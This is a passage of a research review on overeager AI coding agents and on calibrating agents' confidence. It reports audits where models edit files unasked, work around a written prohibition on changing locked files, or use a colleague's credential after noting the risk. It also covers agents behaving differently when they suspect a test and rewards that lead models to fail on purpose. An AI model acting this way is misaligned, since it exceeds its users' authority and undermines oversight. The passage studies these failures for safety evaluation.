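Invented scenarios may differ from real work in ways that affect an agent's behaviour. Lim and Neo reduced this problem in November 2026 by continuing real sessions, a method they call continuation audits. They took 100 sessions in which developers had worked with Claude Code on public projects, and used a model to choose a natural place to cut each record. The model under test then took over as the agent for up to three exchanges, while a model played the user and wrote the results of the agent's commands. Testing three models in three scenarios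 on each of the 100 sessions gave 900 audits.

A judge model checked realism by comparing 90 of the audits with real sessions from a separate set and picking the more realistic record in each pair. It picked the audits in 42% of their comparisons, the original sessions without invented continuations in 43%, and scenarios that a model had invented from scratch in only 29%. DeepSeek V4 Flash both wrote the continuations and judged the pairs, so it may have overlooked flaws typical of its own writing.

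The rates depended far more on the scenario than on the model.

| Scenario | Sessions in which the agent overstepped, per 100 | Model with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's credential fails and a colleague's is nearby | 1 to 6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| The user only asks questions | 6 to 31 | Kimi K3 |
| The task requires a change to a locked file | 87 to 94 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| The same, with a written rule against changing locked files | 0 to 13 | Kimi K3 |

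The rates for credentials are low partly because in some audits the agent never came across the colleague's credential. The rates for questions depend on a strict definition that counts any change to a file as overstepping. A person who reviewed ten of these audits disagreed with the judge on three, each time because the agent had edited only comments or documentation.

Serious overreach was uncommon. On a scale from 1 to 10 for overeagerness, the three models averaged between 1.4 and 1.5, and about seven in ten audits received the lowest score.

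### False beliefs and excess initiative

Each of these rates includes both agents that misjudged the scope of their authority and agents that disregarded it, so none of them measures overconfidence alone. Better calibration could help only the agents that misjudged their scope.

The written reasoning in the audits contains examples of both. After a user asked whether there was a better way to handle a process, Kimi K3 considered whether the question was also an invitation to make changes, then edited the file on that guess without checking. In a locked-file session with a written prohibition, Kimi K3 noted that the rule was a hard constraint and then looked for a way around it. In a session involving a colleague's credential, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that switching accounts might be risky and immediately switched. Overconfidence explains the last two cases poorly, because each agent had already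 written down a reason to stop.

Removing the statement of scope, as Qu and colleagues did, cannot separate the two explanations either. An agent that reads the statement learns where the boundary is and is also reminded that boundaries matter. Either effect could cause a drop in harmful actions when the statement is included.

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that information had a larger effect. It tested five models on simulated office and technical tasks, such as restoring a failed service. Agents on long tasks often work from a summary of earlier steps because the full record no longer fits. Agents took an unauthorised action in 62% of 250 runs when the summary left out the limits on their authority, and in none of another 250 runs when they could still see those limits. These models rarely broke a rule they could see, although Kimi K3's behaviour in the audits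 shows that other models sometimes do.

Missing information is different from overconfidence. An agent that has lost the rule about approval may never have considered whether it needs approval. A well-calibrated agent would recognise that it does not know and ask, but Ying and colleagues did not collect confidence estimates.

An agent that changes something without opening the relevant files is relying on an unchecked belief, so its reading habits offer another clue. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) recorded reading problems separately from unrequested changes. On coding tasks, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a reading problem in 23% of cases, changed unrelated files in 1% and deleted none. However, the reading problems include both reading too little and reading more than the task needed. Counting these separately would be more useful for studying calibration.

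The benchmark by Qu and colleagues has a category called name similarity, which seems close to the mistake in the `checkout-test` example. The team published results by category for one repeat, in which no agent triggered a name-similarity trap. This may be good news, but the team lists several kinds of overreach that its rules cannot detect.

To separate the explanations, a researcher could question copies of the agent paused just before the action, as in the test proposed for the PocketOS agent, but would ask two questions: how likely the agent's factual belief is to be true (for example, that the folder contains only test files), and how likely the user is to approve of the action. If both estimates are high and the action causes harm, that would suggest a false belief. If either estimate is low and the agent acts anyway, that would suggest excess initiative or a failure to act on doubt.

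### An experiment with three factors

A search in early December 2026 found no study that varies confidence, speed and authority separately. Little research connects authority with overeager behaviour, either. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that none of those on access control addressed overeager actions.

In an illustrative design, each of the three factors has a low and a high level, giving 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, or cells. The researcher writes 35 clean-up tasks and runs each one once in every cell, for 280 runs with one model. All runs take place in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a company's systems, so they can't affect real data. Some folders with test-like names contain customer records, and the agent can open any folder before deleting it.

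| Factor | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | An inventory lists the folders by name only | An outdated inventory also describes them as test data |
| Speed | Each deletion waits ten simulated minutes before taking effect | Each deletion takes effect at once |
| Authority | The agent's credential covers one project | The credential covers all the company's storage |

**Confidence** is the hardest factor to vary because nobody can set it directly. The folders have the same contents at both confidence levels, so an agent that trusts the outdated inventory becomes more confident without becoming more accurate. The researcher has to confirm this by asking separate copies of the agent for their estimates just before the first deletion. If the estimates hardly differ between the levels, the experiment has not tested the effect of confidence.

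Researchers can change an open model's confidence without changing the evidence it is given. Kumaran and colleagues compared a model's internal activity on 25 questions it had answered with high confidence and 25 it had answered with low confidence. All 50 answers were correct, so the comparison reflected confidence rather than accuracy. They then added the average difference to the model's internal activity, or subtracted it, while the model worked on new questions. This changed how often the model abstained, which they attribute mainly to a shift in confidence rather than a change in its decision rule. So far this has been shown only for multiple-choice questions, and the method might have other effects on an agent with tools.

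A record of past failures would be a poor substitute. For several models in the contract experiment, such records reduced the share of offers accepted much more than they reduced stated confidence. A researcher who used them could therefore mistake the effect of general caution for the effect of lower confidence.

**Speed** matters because a delay gives someone time to intervene. At both speed levels, a scripted supervisor examines each deletion after five simulated minutes and notices a fixed share of the wrong ones. At the low level, the supervisor can still cancel the deletion. The agent should get the same instructions at both levels, because it might take more risks if it knew about the delay.

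The **authority** levels should differ only in what the credential permits. The request, and therefore the scope, stays the same. The narrow credential must still allow some harmful deletions, because otherwise the low-authority level would produce less harm by definition.

The main outcome is whether at least one harmful deletion takes effect during the run. The researcher should write the rules for deciding this before the first run and count attempted deletions separately. If the delay reduces completed deletions but not attempts, the supervisor prevented the harm and the agent behaved no differently.

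Besides the records needed to reconstruct an incident, the log of each run should contain:

- the time of every command and of every intervention
- the files that the agent opened before each deletion
- attempts that failed or that the supervisor cancelled
- any questions that the agent asked
- the state of all files before and after the run
- whether the agent finished the legitimate part of the task

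The last item guards against a misleading result, because an agent that does nothing will cause no harm.

### How many runs the experiment needs

The researcher uses every run to test all three factors. To measure the effect of confidence, the researcher compares the four high-confidence cells with the four low-confidence cells, which gives 140 runs on each side. The same 280 runs can also be split in half by speed or by authority to measure those effects.

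Suppose the harmful share is p₁ = 5% on one side and p₂ = 15% on the other, with an average of p̄ = 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each side needs about

[1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)² ≈ 140

runs. The expected result is 7 harmful runs on one side and 21 on the other. A more conservative calculation, suited to Fisher's exact test, gives about 160 runs per side, or 40 per cell. Both calculations treat the runs as independent. Because each task appears in every cell, the final analysis should compare runs of the same task, which usually makes the estimate more precise.

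The difference between a factor's high and low averages does not show how the factors combine. If 5% of runs are harmful in seven cells and 45% in the cell where all three factors are high, the average for each factor is (45 + 5 + 5 + 5)/4 = 15% on its high side and 5% on its low side. These averages would suggest three separate effects of ten points each, although no factor has any effect unless the other two are high. The researcher should therefore publish results for all eight cells.

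An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. To test whether confidence matters more when authority is broad, the researcher calculates the effect of confidence at each level of authority and subtracts one from the other. This calculation uses four groups of only 70 runs each, and their random errors add up, so the standard error is twice as large as for the effect of a single factor. Detecting an interaction of ten points therefore takes about four times as many runs, or 1,120. With 280 runs, the researcher can expect to detect a two-factor interaction only if it is about 20 points or more. For an interaction among all three factors, the standard error is four times as large as for a single factor, and detecting ten points would take about 4,480 runs.

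Some interactions are that large. Ying and colleagues used the same eight-cell structure but tested different factors: pressure to finish, loss of the stated limits, and the availability of an unauthorised action. Their experiment had 1,200 runs across five models and six kinds of task.

| Could the agent see its limits? | Was an unauthorised action available? | Runs with an unauthorised action |
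|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% |
| No | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 9% |
| No | Yes | 55% |

Losing the limits raised the rate of unauthorised actions by 46 points, from 9% to 55%, when such an action was available, and had no effect when none was. Pressure to finish added only 3 points on average. Part of the interaction between losing the limits and availability follows from the design, since no agent can take an unavailable action. The rise from 9% to 55% is stronger evidence because it compares only cases where an unauthorised action was available.

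Testing one factor at a time can give the wrong answer. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) reports two experiments on the effect of telling an agent to judge actions by their overall benefit. The instruction reduced misbehaviour by 23 percentage points in a setting that immediately blocked improper actions, but increased it by 28 points when feedback was weaker.

Results from one model may not apply to another. When Ying and colleagues combined all three of their high-risk conditions in ten more kinds of task, the rate of unauthorised actions ranged from 30% to 92%, depending on the model. A company should therefore test the model and agent software it intends to use.

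### Models that recognise a test

An agent that suspects it is being tested may act more carefully than it would in deployment. It may also take more risks, because it believes that nothing in the sandbox is real. Either reaction makes the measured rate of harm a poor guide to the rate in deployment.

A scan of all 900 continuation audits found no agent that said it was in a test and five that seemed unsure. Two of the five cases came from Kimi K3 in the locked-file scenario, where it questioned whether the lock was part of a test and said that a value in the project looked fake. The same scan flagged one of 100 real sessions, so occasional remarks like these do not prove that a scenario is unrealistic.

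These counts cover only suspicions that an agent wrote down, and an agent may react to signs of a test without mentioning them. All the original sessions came from Claude Code, but none of the three models under test was a Claude model, so each continued a record that another model had written. That mismatch is another possible sign of a test, and the scan did not look for it.

Suppose the system recognises the three-factor experiment as a test in a third of runs, equally often in every cell, and causes no harm in those runs. True harm rates of 5% and 15% would then appear as about 3% and 10%, and the chance of detecting the difference with 140 runs per side would fall from 80% to about 61%.

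Unequal recognition is worse because it can make an effect appear where none exists. Suppose the true rate of harmful actions is 15% at both speeds, but the system recognises the test in a third of the runs with a ten-minute delay and in none of the runs without one. If it does no harm in the runs where it recognises the test, the delay will seem to reduce the rate from 15% to 10%.

The researcher can make the tasks more realistic by basing them on records of real work and filling the sandbox with believable files. After the runs, separate copies of the model can read the trajectories, with the outcomes removed, and estimate how likely each is to come from a test. If the estimates differ between cells, the levels of a factor are not equally realistic, and the researcher should revise the tasks and repeat the experiment.

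Removing the runs in which the agent suspected the data were artificial only partly solves the problem. An agent that examines a folder closely is more likely both to notice that the data are artificial and to avoid a wrong deletion, so leaving out these runs makes agents look more careless than they are. The researcher should report the results with and without these runs, and choose the main analysis before seeing either.

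## Training agents to estimate their own chances

A developer who finds that an agent is overconfident can either retrain it or correct its estimates without changing the agent. Retraining can work, but in several experiments it also made the model worse at its task. Understanding how training makes models overconfident helps explain both the successes and the failures.

### How training produces overconfidence

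A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. This stage, pretraining, penalises the model more the lower the probability it gave to the token that came next, so the model does best when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows why this tends to keep token probabilities calibrated. The paper reprints a 2023 chart in which GPT-4's probabilities for multiple-choice answers were well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that strengthens behaviour that earns a high reward.

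Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the later overconfidence to grading. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting doubt, so it should always guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting doubt, including SWE-bench, which scores an agent's change to a program by whether it passes a set of tests. Developers who choose training methods by such scores will favour models that guess.

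"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90% the penalty is 9 points, so a model that is 90% sure breaks even on average by answering (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0). But the models in the abstention test by Wang and colleagues kept answering whatever the penalty, so new grading rules may change little until developers also train models on them.

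Preference training is another cause of overconfidence. Many developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, gave reward models two copies of the same answer, one with a confidence score of 0 to 3 attached and the other with 7 to 10. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher reward, even when the answer was poor. Language models mostly stated high confidence after preference training, while their earlier versions stated a wider range of confidence levels.

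*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found a related bias in wording. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The human raters who supplied the preference data also marked down hedging but had no preference for emphasis, so the training seems to have discouraged hedging more than it encouraged emphatic claims. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers may have changed their preference data since.

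Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers usually gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The reward is the same whether the model states 20% confidence or 99%, so training does not correct a habit of stating high confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in this way on questions that require facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. After training, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.37 and its AUROC was 0.50, the same as if it had claimed certainty in every answer. On six other sets of questions, accuracy barely changed, but ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

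### How a scoring rule changes the incentive

Developers can make the reward depend on stated confidence as well. A common method deducts the squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, which is the Brier score for a single attempt. Suppose an agent succeeds at 30% of certain tasks. If it says 30%, its average loss is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If it says 90%, its average loss is 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57. For a true chance p and a stated chance q, the average loss is

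p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Only the second term depends on the agent's estimate, q, and it is smallest when q = p. A penalty with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The unsquared gap is not a proper scoring rule. An agent with a 30% chance of success would lose 0.42 on average by reporting 30% but only 0.30 by reporting 0%, so training would push its confidence towards zero.

Even a proper scoring rule can reward deliberate failure if it is the whole reward. An agent that fails on purpose and reports a 0% chance of success loses nothing, while one that tries loses 0.21. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with only the squared penalty in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, and its accuracy fell almost to zero on all four sets of questions. These included easy maths problems that the same model solved 95% of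 the time when trained for success.

Damani and colleagues close the loophole by adding 1 to the score when the agent succeeds. The agent with a 30% chance of success now averages 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09 if it tries and says 30%, −0.27 if it tries and says 90%, and 0 if it fails on purpose and says 0%. An agent that accurately reports its chance of success, p, averages p − p(1 − p) = p², so it also benefits from raising p.

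Too large a penalty relative to the reward for success can make giving up the better choice. If the penalty counts double, the same agent earns 0.30 − 0.42 = −0.12 by trying, and it does better by giving up on any task with a chance of success below 50%. Tan and colleagues tested this weighting on questions from which they had removed some of the relevant paragraphs. Compared with training for success alone, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on the easiest questions and from 21% to 10% on the hardest. Accuracy fell to zero on one set of maths problems but hardly changed on another. Towards the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

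### Why rare, damaging errors need a different penalty

Tan and colleagues also show how these rewards relate to the tests that Kalai and colleagues propose. Stating 70% confidence is like taking many such tests at once, answering in those with a threshold below 70% and declining in the rest. The reward used by Damani and colleagues is equivalent to weighting the test at each threshold t by 2(1 − t), so tests with thresholds near 100% count for almost nothing.

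The squared penalty is a poor fit for irreversible actions. The overconfident agent in the earlier deletion example puts its chance of being right at 99.9% when the true figure is 98%. This small error leads it to act alone, which on average loses about 18 points more than asking. But the error adds only 0.019², or about 0.0004, to its expected squared penalty, so training would do little to correct it.

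Another reward that Tan and colleagues tested gives c for a success and c + ln(1 − c) for a failure, where c is the stated confidence and ln is the natural logarithm. The average reward is again highest when the agent reports its true chance of success, and the agent never gains by failing on purpose. Stating 99.9% when the true chance is 98% lowers the average reward by about 0.04, roughly 100 times as much as under the previous reward. In practice, training with this reward can still harm performance. On one set of maths problems, accuracy on the easiest questions fell from 53% to 33%, although on the other three sets it stayed within 3 percentage points of the accuracy achieved by training for success alone.

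A developer could therefore choose a reward that favours caution for an agent with broad permissions. Training would still require many examples of the relevant actions, because an agent that makes one mistake in fifty produces few mistakes to learn from.

### Results of the combined reward

Damani and colleagues trained their model on 20,000 questions, some of which lacked one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then analyzed its uncertainty, then gave its confidence as a number. Its ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained only for success, and its AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.50. Accuracy was almost the same (62.1% and 63.0%).

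The benefit carried over only partly to the six other sets of questions. Expected calibration error (ECE) on those sets was 0.21, much better than the 0.46 after ordinary training but still large. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

The reward improved calibration much more than the written analysis did. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an ECE of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis. Merely adding "consider how sure you are" to an agent's instructions is therefore unlikely to improve its calibration much.

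In one variation, Damani and colleagues had the model imitate 500 examples with analyses of uncertainty written by a stronger model before reinforcement learning on maths problems. This warm-up improved ECE on unfamiliar tasks from 0.25 to 0.18 but cut accuracy on them from 50.9% to 43.8%, below the 47.8% the model scored before any of this training. They suspect the warm-up made the model forget other skills.

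*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) suggests why calibration training can work without making a model better at its task. The model already had an internal signal of its uncertainty, and training mainly improved how it turned that signal into a stated confidence figure. After training, the model stated low confidence for most of its errors.

Models also tend to use only a few confidence figures, which limits what they can learn from calibration rewards. If a model never outputs 40%, training cannot reinforce that figure where it would be accurate. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that this problem persists throughout training with calibration rewards. It proposes sampling several answers to each question and, before the reward training, teaching the model confidence targets based partly on how many of those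 answers were right.

The problem also affects forecasts made before a task. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. The estimates made before reasoning collapsed to a handful of values and recovered only when a first stage of training was devoted to them.

### Agents that search and run code

An agent's confidence also depends on what its tools return. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, January 2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B: one without tools, one instructed to use a tool, and one trained to use it through reinforcement learning. The table gives the average confidence each version stated on questions that all three got wrong.

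| Questions | Tool | No tool | Instructed to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA (facts) | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | Code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | Code | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500 (maths) | Code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

The model became more confident in its wrong answers when it used search, and less confident when it ran code. Xuan and colleagues suggest that this is because a search nearly always returns something, relevant or not, whereas a program that crashes clearly signals a mistake. But search was tested on factual questions and code on maths, so the subject may explain some of the difference. Even with code, the model's average confidence in its wrong answers was 87%, which is far too high.

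The team then trained three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters to search, answer and state their confidence, using several rewards. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions, which was part of its training, and SimpleQA Verified, which was not.

| Reward | Natural Questions: accuracy, ECE, AUROC | SimpleQA Verified: accuracy, ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 43.1%, 0.53, 0.60 | 34.8%, 0.61, 0.70 |
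| Success minus the full squared penalty | 22.3%, 0.09, 0.94 | 21.2%, 0.03, 0.98 |
| Success minus a third of the penalty | 44.5%, 0.31, 0.68 | 35.8%, 0.20, 0.74 |
| Separate scales for right and wrong answers | 45.5%, 0.30, 0.70 | 36.6%, 0.19, 0.76 |

The second row uses the same reward that Damani and colleagues used without losing accuracy, but here it roughly halved accuracy on Natural Questions. Their proof concerns which behaviour earns the most reward, and training does not always find that behaviour. At a stated confidence of c, this reward gives 1 − (1 − c)² for success and −c² for failure, a difference of 2c. Once a model has learned to state 5% confidence, success earns only 0.10 more than failure, so the reward does little to encourage better answers. Cutting the squared penalty to a third of its size keeps the difference at 0.67 or more.

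The AUROC of 0.94, normally an excellent score, probably reflects the loss of accuracy here, since a model that gives up on a question can easily predict that it will fail. Reports of calibration after training should therefore include task success on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. With the same reward, Qwen2.5-7B became more accurate on Natural Questions (from 61.1% to 65.2%) but much less accurate on SimpleQA Verified (from 40.7% to 24.4%).

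The reward in the last row avoids the problem by giving at least 1 for any right answer and at most 0 for any wrong one, and adjusting for confidence within each range. It improved calibration and discrimination without lowering the 3B model's accuracy. It also improved calibration when the agent ran code. ECE fell by more than half on MATH-500, from 0.15 to 0.06, but only from 0.69 to 0.57 on the harder AIME 2024.

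### Training each step on the final outcome

All of these rewards apply to confidence in a finished answer. Someone supervising an agent would also like to know partway through a run whether it is likely to succeed. Hathidara (October 2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent to estimate its chance of success at every step. The study mainly used Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks.

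The agent made six attempts at each task. The reward penalized every estimate made during an attempt by its squared difference from the final outcome, success or failure. It also included task success and a small bonus to discourage the estimates from collapsing to a single value. Hathidara compared four versions of this reward with a control that rewarded success and a correctly formatted confidence figure, whatever its value.

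Expected calibration error (ECE) over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while in the control it stayed at 0.43. Calibration improved without reducing task success, which remained at about 20% throughout.

Much of the improvement came from learning that success is rare. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs. That share is below the 20% success rate because failed runs have more steps. A constant estimate of 6% would have had an ECE near zero.

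Discrimination improved less. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.74–0.79. Among the most confident tenth of these steps, the share from successful runs rose from 49% to 56–66%.

To find out what the agent had learned, Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. AUROC did not reliably change on this comparison. It was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards. The agent had become better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not at noticing that a particular attempt was going wrong. Its estimates could help someone decide which tasks to assign it, but would be a weak basis for stopping a run.

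Results were somewhat better in a second game, TextWorld, where AUROC between attempts at the same task rose by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full run. A 14-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld also improved slightly, from 0.70 to 0.73 over all tasks. Live tests in a simulated shop had too few successes to be informative. Hathidara trained each version only once. The study also used a separate agent for each game, so it does not show whether the skill carries over to unfamiliar work.

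### Correcting the estimates from outside

Rescaling takes much less compute than retraining but, like the relabelling in the earlier 100-task example, it leaves discrimination unchanged. One common method, temperature scaling, raises the odds to a fixed power fitted to past estimates and their outcomes. With a power of one half, for example, 95% confidence (odds of 19 to 1) falls to 81% (about 4.4 to 1).

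In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) applied temperature scaling to token probabilities from the last step of agents' runs. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.14, while AUROC stayed at 0.61. On Humanity's Last Exam, which is much harder, ECE fell only from 0.69 to 0.44. One possible reason is that temperature scaling, unlike relabelling, moves high estimates towards 50% but never below it, so they remain too high for an agent that nearly always fails.

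The team's own method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, uses the whole run to estimate the chance of success. It calculates 48 features from the token probabilities at every step, including how confidence changes between steps, how unstable it is within a step, how the run begins and ends, and the run's length. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then combines these features into the estimate. When trained on 100 to 400 runs with known outcomes, it had lower and more stable errors than neural networks trained on the same data.

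| Questions | Agent's stated confidence: ECE, AUROC | Holistic Trajectory Calibration: ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.12, 0.66 | 0.07, 0.75 |
| GPQA | 0.45, 0.59 | 0.10, 0.71 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.66, 0.61 | 0.03, 0.64 |

The method clearly improved discrimination on the first two sets. On Humanity's Last Exam, the estimates separated successes from failures only slightly better than before, so the very low ECE mostly shows that the average estimate was correct. No single warning sign worked on every set, but features of the first and last steps were most often the best predictors. On GPQA, a hesitant ending was an especially useful sign of failure.

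Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a calibrator fitted to one kind of task worked on another. One fitted to SimpleQA did slightly better on HotpotQA than a calibrator fitted to HotpotQA itself, but its ECE on GPQA was 0.30. A calibrator fitted to exam-style multiple-choice questions had an ECE of 0.50 on Humanity's Last Exam, although its AUROC was as good as that of one fitted directly to the exam. It still ranked runs by their chance of success equally well, but its average estimate no longer matched the actual success rate. In such cases, rescaling the estimates using a modest number of new runs might be enough.

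Fitting one calibrator to seven datasets made it more robust. On GAIA, a set of tasks that require planning and tools, its ECE was 0.12, compared with 0.14 for a calibrator fitted to GAIA, but its AUROC was slightly lower (0.65 versus 0.69).

### Choosing a method, and the gap at the frontier

The figures below come from different models and tasks, so they show what kind of improvement each method gives and are not a ranking.

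| Method | Data it needs | Effect on discrimination | Results on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | Past estimates with known outcomes | None | Unreliable if the success rate changes |
| Combined reward (Damani and colleagues) | 20,000 questions with known answers, and access to retrain the model | AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 | ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training |
| Separate scales for right and wrong answers (Xuan and colleagues) | Questions with known answers, a search tool, and access to retrain the model | AUROC from 0.60 to 0.70 | ECE of 0.19, compared with 0.61 after ordinary training |
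| Final outcome at each step (Hathidara) | Repeated attempts in a simulator, and access to retrain the model | Better between tasks, but not reliably between attempts | No test beyond the game used for training |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration (Zhang and colleagues) | A few hundred runs with known outcomes and token probabilities | AUROC from 0.66 to 0.75 on SimpleQA | Good on similar tasks, but ECE of 0.30 to 0.50 on some others |

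None of the studies in the table retrained a frontier model. The largest model they retrained had 14 billion parameters, and *CALIBER* went up to 30 billion. Zhang and colleagues tested larger models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, but much stronger ones have since replaced them. A more capable model might learn to estimate its chances more accurately, but it might also learn to exploit a badly designed reward more quickly. Damani and colleagues warn that larger models in particular may learn to fail on purpose when the reward covers only calibration.

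The tasks are also very different from work where overconfidence is dangerous. They are questions, maths problems and games, where a wrong answer does no damage and a program or another model can check the result. Labelling an agent's decision to delete a folder as right or wrong is much harder, and may not be possible until weeks later, when somebody needs the files.

Most companies cannot retrain the frontier models they use, and many providers do not reveal token probabilities. These companies can still collect the agent's stated confidence, record how each run turned out, and rescale the confidence to match the results. To also better distinguish successful runs from failed ones, they could fit a simple model to features they can observe themselves, such as the type of task, the number of steps and the number of failed commands. They would have to test this model on their own runs, because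 the published results for Holistic Trajectory Calibration depend on token probabilities.

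## Deciding when an agent should act, ask or stop

A confidence estimate reduces harm only if some rule connects it to what the agent does next. The simplest rule is for the agent to act alone when its confidence is above a threshold and ask otherwise. The right threshold depends on the possible loss, so a single threshold for all actions will be too strict for some and too lax for others.

### A separate threshold for each class of action

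Tomašev and colleagues suggest sorting tasks by how severe a failure would be, how hard the result is to verify and whether the effects can be undone. Sending an email or deleting a database needs stricter limits than drafting the email or flagging a database entry. The sorting should depend on an action's effect rather than the command's name, since deleting a folder can be undone only if the folder has a backup.

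Suppose a company has records of 1,000 past actions by an agent. Each record includes the confidence the agent stated just before acting and a later check of whether the action was right.

| Stated confidence | Actions | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| 95% to 98% | 250 | 20 | 8% |
| 90% to 94% | 150 | 24 | 16% |
| 80% to 89% | 120 | 36 | 30% |
| Below 80% | 80 | 40 | 50% |

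Adding up the groups from the top gives the result of each possible threshold. At a 95% threshold, for example, the agent takes 650 actions alone and gets 28 (4.3%) wrong.

| The agent acts alone at | Share done alone | Error rate among them | Error rate in the least confident group let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any confidence | 100% | 12.8% | 50% |
| 80% or more | 92% | 9.6% | 30% |
| 90% or more | 80% | 6.5% | 16% |
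| 95% or more | 65% | 4.3% | 8% |
| 99% or more | 40% | 2.0% | 2% |

Coverage is the share of actions the agent takes without asking. Raising the threshold for acting alone lowers both coverage and the error rate, but each step catches fewer errors per review than the one before. The first step sends 80 actions to a person and catches 40 errors, or one for every two reviews. The last step sends another 250 actions and catches 20 errors, or one for every 12.5 reviews.

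The last column is the one to compare with the break-even error rate derived earlier, which was the cost of asking divided by the gap between a right and a wrong result. Suppose the break-even rate is 5%. A threshold of 95% looks acceptable because the average error rate is 4.3%, but the agent is wrong 8% of the time in the group between 95% and 98%, so it should ask about those actions. With a gain of 1 for a right action and a cost of 2 for asking, as in the earlier example, the thresholds are:

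| Class of action | Loss if wrong | Break-even error rate | The agent acts alone at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a folder that has a backup | 10 | 18% | 90% or more |
| Changing a setting that colleagues share | 39 | 5% | 99% or more |
| Deleting a folder that has no backup | 1,000 | 0.2% | No confidence level |

Because this agent is overconfident, a company that took its confidence at face value would set the first two thresholds too low, at 82% and 95%.

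These thresholds assume that the agent is equally reliable in every class, which is unlikely, so each class needs its own records. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the values that an agent fills in when it uses a tool, such as the recipient and body of an email. If recipients make up 2% of values, an agent can get half of them wrong and still meet an overall error limit of 1%. The paper's method gives each kind of value its own threshold and error limit, and pools the rarest kinds because they have too few examples.

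Sometimes no threshold is good enough, as in the last row. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper, also limits the number of cases sent for review to what the available reviewers can handle. If no threshold meets both the error and review limits, the system does not qualify to work alone, and nobody may relax the threshold after seeing the test errors. In the example, a 99% threshold sends 600 of 1,000 actions to reviewers. A company that can review only 200 should give the agent fewer tasks of that class instead of lowering the threshold to 90%.

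### Checking the threshold on new cases

A threshold chosen because it performed best on past runs tends to do worse on new ones (the winner's curse), so it needs to be tested on runs that weren't used to choose it. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built such a test for companies deciding whether to deploy an agent. They ran 16 combinations of model and agent software on 750 questions about hospital patients, such as whether someone developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent had to search the patient's record, apply the clinical standard, choose one of four verdicts and state its confidence.

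The team randomly split the questions into two halves of 375. On the first half, they found the threshold that sent the fewest verdicts to a reviewer while reaching a target reliability, meaning the share of all cases that end up right, with or without review. They then applied the same threshold to the second half. A system qualified only if the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for its reliability reached the target.

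To allow for luck, the team aimed five points above the target on the first half. Across the range of targets, 95% of the thresholds then qualified on the second half, whereas only 46% would have qualified without this margin.

Two systems with almost the same unaided accuracy needed very different amounts of review to qualify at a target of 76%.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review (first half) | 72.8% | 72.5% |
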